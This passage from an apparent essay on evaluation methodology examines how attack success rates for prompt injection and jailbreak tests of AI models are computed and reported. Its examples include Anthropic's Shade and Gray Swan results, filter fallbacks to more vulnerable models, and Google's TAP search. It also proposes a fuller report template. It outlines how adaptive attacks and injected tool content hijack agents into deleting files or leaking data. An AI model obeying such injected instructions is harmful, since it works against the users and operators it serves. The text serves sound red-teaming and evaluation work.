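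In the original Shade test, the older model, Opus 4.8, answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests it answered and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the overall success rate of 9.26% almost entirely measures Opus 4.8.

With the stronger attacker, the older model answered about 64% of requests, and all the successful attacks were among these. The overall success rate was 56.87%, so attacks succeeded on about 89% of the requests the older model answered (56.87% / 0.64). None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack.

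The cyber misuse filter seems to have made the coding agent easier to hijack by passing requests to a more vulnerable model. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

Without probes, the relevant rate for someone who uses the product is 56.87%, since users get the older model's answers too. That figure isn't the rate for Fable 5.1 alone. The zero successes in 2,826 requests don't establish that rate either, because Fable 5.1 answered only the requests the filter let through, and the blocked ones may have included the attacks most likely to work. A developer could check this by rerunning the blocked requests with the fallback turned off.

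It is harder to tell how attempts without a valid response were counted. If each attempt is one request, the published figures fit two readings. About 50 of the 8,000 attempts may have had no valid response and been counted as failures, or about 900 may have had none and been left out of the rate. In the second case, the rate over all attempts would be 8.2% instead of 9.26%. Readers could tell which reading is right if the card also gave the number of attempts without a valid response.

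How a system blocks requests can matter even when its safety score doesn't change. In tests by the security company Reco, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 had nearly identical safety scores, but 61% of Fable 5's responses were empty, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. An empty response keeps the attacker from succeeding, but it also gives the user no answer, and a test harness could misclassify it as a technical fault.

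### The same model in two reports

It is risky to compare a new model's rate with the one published for its predecessor, as readers often do, even when both rates come from the same developer and the tests share a name.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. The card for Fable 5.1 reports 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Between the two reports, the benchmark gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic began requiring outside testers to keep its blocking filters on.

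On the same version of the test, Fable 5.1's attack success rate was about a fifth of Opus 5's. A reader who compared its 1.0% with the older 2.0%, which came from a different version of the test, would conclude that the new model had only halved the risk. Anthropic makes the same-version comparison possible by retesting older models, which is the best way to handle a changing benchmark.

The discrepancy is larger for Fable 5. Digital Applied (2026) quotes a rate of 0.41% from Fable 5's June system card for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The later card gives 9.70%. Fallbacks probably explain part of the increase, because Anthropic included them in this test for the first time and Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests. They can't easily explain all of it, since Opus 4.8's own rate in June was only 2.09%. The attacker or the filters may also have differed.

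Reports sometimes mislabel the configuration they tested. Gray Swan discovered that runs labeled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used the reasoning mode because a default setting had changed. The earlier rates were real measurements, but of a different configuration from the one listed in the table. Anthropic corrected the settings and disclosed the error.

Developers also change tests because models have become too good at them. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says the company trained an automated attacker partly because its latest models had already saturated the common robustness tests.

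For GPT-5.2, OpenAI dealt with saturation by removing prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark that all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently handled safely. The remaining prompts distinguish models better but represent a harder population. Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* quotes a score of 0.878 for GPT-5.2 Instant, meaning 12.2% of responses were judged unsafe. If OpenAI had removed half the prompts, the rate on the full set would be about 6.1%. OpenAI also attributed some of the errors to the grader, so part of the 12.2% isn't unsafe behavior.

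### Can a reader compare two developers?

According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. In a direct injection, the user tries to override higher-priority instructions. An indirect injection arrives in content that a tool returns, such as an email or a web page, and is the kind Anthropic tested. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% for direct injection and 2.87% for indirect injection. Anyone who runs agents on outside material needs the indirect rate, which is almost 300 times the direct rate.

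This 2.87% can't be meaningfully compared with the rates for Fable 5.1, because the attacks and tasks differ in each case. Fable 5.1's 0.1% on the Gray Swan benchmark would make Anthropic's model look far safer, its 9.26% on Shade's coding tasks would make OpenAI's look safer, and its 2.64% on browser tasks would make them look about the same.

OpenAI's rates for the earlier GPT-5.6 models are averages over its own test environments. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives rates for indirect prompt injection of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, and warns that they are not probabilities of a breach in real use. Comparing these three models with each other is much easier to defend than comparing them with Claude, because OpenAI chose the tests for all three.

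OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop in requests not refused, from 41% to 8.5%, is good evidence of progress on those tests. But the share not refused, like any count of refusals, is not an attack success rate. OpenAI presents these refusals as an improvement in the model itself, separate from the system-level classifiers it also puts around the model.

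Google measures attack success in yet another way. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that Google first constructs an injection and then measures how often it succeeds across many conversation histories that the attacker has not seen. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, an adaptive attack called TAP succeeded 99.8% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5. TAP generates candidate injections, tests them on the target, and keeps the promising ones.

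The denominator therefore excludes attempts made during the search, which count as the attacker's preparation. The 53.6% is the success rate for an attacker who prepares one strong injection and uses it on many people. Shade's 9.26% is the share of all its attempts that worked. The two calculations could give very different numbers even with the same model and scenarios.

A shared benchmark gives a better comparison. On Gray Swan's, with 15 attempts, the rate was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Three differences remain:

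- Gray Swan tested the Claude models with Anthropic's general filters but without its injection-specific ones. Anthropic understands that the other models ran on their public services, with whatever safeguards those include.
- The attacks came from competitions against particular models, which tend to do worse on the benchmark as a result. Anthropic left those models out of its comparison, but their successors may share some of their weaknesses.
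- Gray Swan did not test Qwen 3.8 on graphical tasks, where most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred. Its average therefore covers a different mix.

The gap between Fable 5.1 and most of its competitors is probably too large for these differences to explain, so a reader can conclude that Fable 5.1 resists this collection of known attacks better than they do. The rates don't show how the models would compare against an attacker trained on each one. In coding tasks, Fable 5.1's rate was 0.3% with 15 known attacks per scenario, but the stronger Shade attacker broke 38 of 40 scenarios in 200 attempts.

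### When success is an action

In a test of agents, success can be an event that a program detects, such as a deleted file or an email sent to the attacker, so no one has to judge a text. Anthropic's browser test uses such a program, and *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark of attacks on agents doing long office tasks, also verifies success deterministically.

A program of this kind always returns the same verdict for the same final state, and a warning about laundry detergent can't change that verdict. But it can still misapply the success criterion. A check for an email to one address will miss an agent that leaks the same data through a web form. If the criterion is whether the agent obeyed the attacker, the check will also miss an agent that tried to send the email but got the address wrong.

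The last case can make an incompetent agent look secure. Suppose agent A follows 20% of injected instructions but carries out only half of those correctly, while agent B follows 12% and carries out 95% of those correctly. Their measured attack success rates are 10% and 11.4%. A is more easily deceived despite its lower rate, and that rate will rise when its developer makes it more capable. The problem would be visible if evaluators recorded attempted and completed actions separately.

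Agents can also run out of time, get stuck on an early step, or stop to wait for the user's permission. Some never open the page with the hidden instruction, so the attack can't work. A tester who counts all of these runs as failed attacks gets the success rate across all attempted tasks, which is reasonable if the test's limits match those in real use. Dropping unfinished runs may raise or lower the rate, because an injection can be what keeps an agent from finishing.

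Anthropic avoided one of these problems by choosing browser environments in which the model always encounters the attack. Its 2.64% is therefore a rate given exposure. For a rate over all tasks, a reader has to multiply:

Rate per task = share of tasks that expose the agent × success rate given exposure.

If one task in 1,000 exposed the agent to an attack of this kind, attacks would succeed in about 0.003% of tasks. The share of tasks exposed depends on what attackers do and where the agent goes, so a laboratory test can't measure it.

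With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none of the browser attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 environments. The Decoder's headline that Opus 5 "may have solved" the problem is based on a similar result, zero successes in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable. For Fable 5.1 the limit is 2.7%, and the attacks used to test it had been developed against an older model. A zero on this test is encouraging evidence of resistance to known attacks, but it doesn't support the headline's much broader claim.

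### What developers hold back and what they could publish

Developers have sound reasons not to publish everything. Anyone who reads a working attack, or a precise account of what triggers a filter, can use it. When Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the alignment section of the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic said it did not want the card to disclose competitively sensitive information, draw undue attention to ways of misusing the model, or include claims the company had not substantiated well enough. Promptfoo likewise did not publish the worst outputs from its test of GPT-5.2.

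Companies such as Gray Swan also have reason to keep their test sets private, because developers might train on public ones, and Anthropic keeps its own 110 browser environments out of training. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce much of a developer's evidence. They also can't measure Anthropic's model alone, because Anthropic requires outside evaluations to run with its blocking filters on.

These reasons apply to the content of attacks and the details of defenses, but not to most of the gaps in the table. Anthropic could fill some of those gaps without helping an attacker. It could publish the number of attempts without a valid response and say how it counted them. It could also say how it determined whether a coding attack had succeeded, and how often a human check of a sample agreed with the results.

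The most useful addition would be the number of successes in each scenario, under labels such as "scenario 17" that don't reveal its content. With those 40 counts for the original Shade test, a reader could calculate the at-least-once rate for any budget up to 200 attempts and a confidence interval for the 9.26% success rate. Without them, the 95% margin of error for a wider population of coding tasks could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points, depending on how the successes were spread over the 31 scenarios that had any.

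Anthropic already gives intervals elsewhere in the card. On 300 election-related requests that break its rules, the harmless rate for the model without a system prompt is 99.67% ± 0.66%. This range extends above 100%, which suggests that Anthropic used the normal approximation. A Wilson interval would put the failure rate between 0.06% and 1.9%. In the prompt injection tables, Anthropic marks the best score in each column and notes that the marking ignores the margin of error, but it doesn't give the margin.

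A breakdown by narrow type of attack would help customers decide where they need extra protection, but it would also show attackers where to start. A developer could publish broad categories immediately and finer ones after repairing the weaknesses. There is little such risk in publishing the test's date and version, the number of scenarios it shares with the previous test, and which filters were on. Those details would have explained most of the difference between the 0.41% and 9.70% rates for Fable 5.

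## What should a report of an attack success rate contain?

Developers could easily publish which filters were on during a test, but no accepted standard for attack tests requires it. Researchers have proposed several lists of what a report should include, each aimed at a different kind of error. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced NIST AI 800-2, the US government's draft of general guidance on testing language models.

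### What the existing proposals ask for

| Proposal | What to report | Error it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chouldechova and colleagues | The threat model, evidence that the prompts are harmful, and the judge's error rates for each target and attack | Rates that estimate different things, or that differ only because of the judge |
| Maple and colleagues | The rate for every configuration tried, the best and mean rates, and the share of prompts that any configuration broke | A tuned attack that beats an untuned one |
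| Nguyen and colleagues | Matched budgets, a baseline of unchanged requests with the same number of responses, and rates at several budgets | An advantage that comes only from extra attempts |
| Gao | The judge's precision and true positive rate on a human-labeled part of the same data, and a corrected rate beside the raw one | A rate inflated by false positives |
| NIST draft | The objective, the test's settings, the uncertainty, and results for individual items | Claims that go beyond the test |

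The proposals are largely compatible, and a tester could follow all of them. The most detailed is an appendix by Nguyen and colleagues that lists the records another researcher would need to check and repeat a test. The list includes failed calls, retries and judge outputs that the software could not interpret. They admit that their own study does not fully follow the list, since it does not document repeated runs or a saved history of the attempts on each request.

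Maple and colleagues argue that existing papers don't fully show the effect of an attack's settings. Some papers give a success rate for each setting, but they rarely show which prompts each setting broke. For example, CodeAttack's success rate on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when the attack used the programming language Go instead of Python. If both rates come from the same prompts, an attacker who tries both languages could break anywhere from 74% to 98% of them.

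None of these proposals has a rule for intercurrent events such as filter stops, although Nguyen and colleagues would record failed calls and Binette and Reiter would state how the tester handles missing data. The eight recommendations for benchmarks in general in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) add two useful items: preparing for contamination (test questions a model has already seen in training) and analyzing errors.

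### The status of NIST AI 800-2

NIST released the draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes several practices in the draft that would also improve attack tests. The draft separates variation between sampled responses from variation between test items. It suggests reporting results for individual items as well as averages, and it calls releasing transcripts an emerging practice.

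The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be required, so that evaluators can tell consistent failures from unpredictable ones. In attack tests, the number of trials is also part of what defines the quantity being estimated.

NIST does not appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, issued guidance that still links to the draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft on November 24, about uplift, the extra help people get from a system.

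Even a final version of the draft would probably not settle how to report an attack success rate, because the draft focuses on what models can do. The network's guidance does not cover red-team testing. The guidance notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate validity and reproducibility, but a tester could meet these broad requirements in many ways.

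### A one-paragraph estimand statement

A tester can combine the proposals with the trial framework by filling in the brackets below:

> The estimand is the [summary measure] over [population of harmful requests and their weights]. The attacker has [access and resources] and uses [attack and configuration] against [target version, system prompt, decoding settings, filters and test dates], with [attempt budget and stopping rule] for each base prompt. An attempt succeeds if [success criterion]. If [intercurrent event] occurs, we apply [strategy].

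A report should define the population of requests, not just name a dataset. If the claim covers only the 50 requests on a list, the report should refer to "these 50 requests". It should also state what counts as success, since naming the judge doesn't specify this. Finally, it should explain how the tester chose the attack configuration and which prompts they used to choose it.

To compare rates, the tester writes one statement for each and checks that the statements differ only where intended. Such statements would have listed "392 responses" for Generation Exploitation and "one response" for GCG, making the mismatch easy to see.

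### What belongs beside the statement

The statement defines the target of the test. Readers also need to know how well the test measured it:

- The judge's errors for each target and attack, including successes it missed, with the number of human labels and the instructions the labelers followed.
- The confidence interval, the method behind it, and whether it applies to a fixed list or a wider population.
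- The random seeds and the number of complete runs. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, 100 responses to each request in one run are not 100 runs.
- The number of attempts without a usable result, the reasons, and how the tester counted them.
- The results of any sensitivity analyses.
- A log with one row for each attempt.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends using the same scoring criteria and graders for every model, so that differences in scores reflect the models' outputs. That is sensible, but the same judge can still have different error rates on different targets, so a report should give those rates separately for each target.

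The log lets other people estimate quantities that the tester did not. Chouldechova and colleagues ran their own experiments because existing logs were not detailed enough for a reanalysis. A useful row would include an anonymous prompt number, the type of harm, the attempt number, the configuration, any filter stop or error, the judge's verdict and any human label. These fields don't reveal a harmful response or a working attack. But outsiders can't apply a different success criterion without the text of the responses, so the tester could let trusted reviewers read them.

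### A complete report for an invented test

Suppose a developer tests an attack that rewords requests on its own chatbot, Assistant M. The usual summary would be "the attack achieves a 37% success rate on Assistant M". A complete report could read as follows:

> The estimand is the share of fraud and malware requests in investigators' case files, all weighted equally, on which the attack succeeds at least once in ten attempts. The target is the public version of Assistant M from March 3 to 7, with its default system prompt, filters and temperature of 1.0. The attacker has an ordinary account and uses one template, which the testers chose on 40 other requests. An attempt succeeds if the response gives correct, specific help toward the goal. A filter stop counts as a failed attempt, and the attacker moves on to the next one. The testers exempted their account from suspension, so the rate applies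 to an attacker who avoids suspension for ten attempts. The testers drew 200 requests at random from several thousand and made all ten attempts on each. The judge flagged 190 responses, on 74 requests. Reviewers read all 190 and confirmed 130 (68%), on 50 requests. From the other 150 requests, they picked 75 at random, read the roughly 620 unflagged responses to them, and found missed successes on three requests. This suggests six such requests among the 150, so the estimated rate is (50 + 6) / 200, or 28%. The 95% interval, based on a normal approximation, is 21% to 35% and covers both the choice of requests and the choice of unflagged responses to read. Reviewers confirmed successes on 38 of the 120 fraud requests (32%) and 12 of the 80 malware requests (15%). Of the 50 requests with confirmed successes, 22 had one success, 12 had two, six had three, four had four, and six had at least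 six, including two that had ten. The filter stopped 260 of the 2,000 attempts. The testers repeated these with the filter off, and reviewers confirmed successes on 11 more requests, which would raise the confirmed rate from 25% to 30.5%. Four other attempts returned no result after three retries. Three of these were on requests that already had a confirmed success, so the four could add at most one request to the total. In a second complete run with new seeds, the judge flagged responses on 71 requests instead of 74. The testers also sent each request unchanged ten times. The judge flagged 40 responses, and reviewers confirmed 32 (80%), on 16 requests (8%). Counting only confirmed successes, 36 requests succeeded only with the attack and two only without it, so the attack raised the success rate by 17 percentage points (95% interval 11 to 23). The log of all attempts, without their text,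 is public.

The 37% in the usual summary is the share of requests with at least one flagged response, 74 out of 200. It correctly counts the judge's verdicts, but it is nine percentage points above the estimate that uses human labels. The developer could also have used the same verdicts to report 9.5%, the share of attempts that the judge flagged. A reader of the one-line summary could not tell which calculation the developer used, or that repeating the plain request also works on at least 8% of requests.

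Readers can also use the complete report to answer other questions. For a casual user who asks once, the confirmed rate is 130 out of 2,000, or 6.5%. For an attacker with five attempts, the counts for each request give a success rate of about 18%. For a scam service that needs the attack to work ten times in a row, it did so on two requests, or 1%. These three figures omit successes that the judge missed, so they may be slightly low.

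### More prompts, more attempts or more labels?

The number of attempts per prompt depends mostly on which rate the tester wants to estimate. To estimate the at-least-once rate for ten attempts, the tester has to make ten attempts per prompt or forecast the rate from fewer. For a one-shot rate, one attempt per prompt is usually enough, and the remaining money can go to more prompts or human labels.

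The developer in the invented test needed some labels, because without them it would have published a figure close to 37%, however many prompts the test used. Testers should normally start with the flagged responses, because each one they confirm is a real success. If they want only the at-least-once rate, they can stop reading a prompt's responses after the first confirmed success.

Additional labels help less once the judge's main errors are known. The 28% estimate has a margin of error of about 6.7 points. Reading the unflagged responses for all 150 requests instead of 75 would take about 620 more labels and reduce the margin only to 6.2 points. Doubling the number of requests to 400, while still checking 75 for missed successes, would reduce it to about 5.3 points. That would take another 2,000 attempts but only about 190 more flagged responses to read, so it is the better choice if suitable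 requests are available.

If a system is very safe, the judge may flag almost nothing, so the main uncertainty is whether it missed any successful attacks. Reviewers should then spend more of their time on unflagged responses, especially those to the most serious requests.

Including the unchanged-request baseline doubles the number of attempts in this example, but it is essential for claiming that the attack's wording is effective. A developer who only wants to know how often this attacker gets help could leave out the baseline and use those attempts to test more prompts.

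### Fixing the estimand before the test

The invented test can produce "success rates" from 1% to 37%. If people choose which rate to report after seeing the results, the attack's inventor will be tempted to publish 37% and the chatbot's developer 6.5%. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating before they develop or run a test. If they refine the procedure along the way, they should record each change, why they made it and how it affected the results.

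Red teamers also need to explore, and they can do this before the test. They can develop the attack on one set of prompts, then write and date the estimand statement, save the analysis code, and run the test on fresh prompts. This works for adaptive attacks too, because the statement fixes the attacker's access, budget and stopping rule but not the wording, which the attacker can still change after every refusal.

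When something unexpected happens, such as an update to the target halfway through testing, the tester should decide how to handle it before looking at how the success rate would change, and report the decision as an addition to the plan. Other summary measures are still worth publishing if the tester labels them as secondary.

A developer could still select results by writing ten dated statements, running ten tests and publishing only the most flattering result. Registering each test with an outside body before it starts would make this harder, because others could ask about tests that were never published.

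### Objections to fuller reports

In response to the objection about cost, Maple and colleagues argue that researchers have often already run several configurations to choose the one they publish, so reporting the others takes little extra work. This is a good answer for existing results, but new runs can be expensive, and Maple and colleagues left commercial frontier models out of their own experiments because of the cost of access. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question whether evaluations that use less computing power count as good practice.

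Human labels are often the larger expense. The main analysis and baseline in the invented test required about 850 labels, or roughly seven hours of reading at half a minute each. Most research groups could do that much labeling for fraud and malware. Experts would need far longer to judge whether instructions for a biological weapon are correct, so a tester might have to accept a smaller sample and a wider interval.

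An interval can also suggest false precision. A range of 21% to 35% looks scientific, but it does not account for the possibility that future attackers will make different requests or find a better template. Leaving out the interval would not remove these uncertainties, and a bare "37%" looks even more exact. A tester can reduce the problem by rounding the rate, stating which sources of variation the interval covers, and putting the results of the sensitivity analyses next to it.

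Someone could also fill in a checklist mechanically, entering "AdvBench", "language-model judge" and "seed 0" without having thought about the population, the success criterion or the variation between runs. No template can prevent this, but some questions are harder to answer without thinking. For example, answering "How would the rate change if filter stops were handled differently?" requires an analysis, and outsiders can check the answer against the log.

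Even a careful report can describe a flawed test. Princeton University researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench distorted their measurements of whether agents could predict their own failures. Nearly all agents scored better when the researchers used only tasks with verified grading. For an attack test, the equivalent check is to read a sample of prompts and responses before trusting any rates.

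Nguyen and colleagues warn against combining compliance, severity, cost and sensitivity to settings into one indicator, because the result can hide what each contributes. But many readers want a single number, and people who decide whether to release a model need summaries. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests that someone built.

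A headline number is reasonable if it estimates one clearly defined quantity and the tester chose it in advance. For the invented test, an abstract could say: "Within ten attempts, the attack obtained real help from Assistant M, with its default filters, for 28% of fraud and malware requests (95% interval 21% to 35%; 200 requests). Human reviewers checked the judge."

When space is short, a report should start with the attempt budget and the unit of counting, because they can make the difference between reporting 6.5% and 28%. It should then give the target's version and filters, the success criterion with a check of the judge, the number and source of the prompts, and the interval. Seeds and most decoding settings can go in an appendix unless the claim is about them. Intercurrent events should get more space the more they could change the result. Four missing attempts out of 2,000 need only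 a clause, but if an older model answered 95% of the requests, as in one of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, that belongs in the headline.
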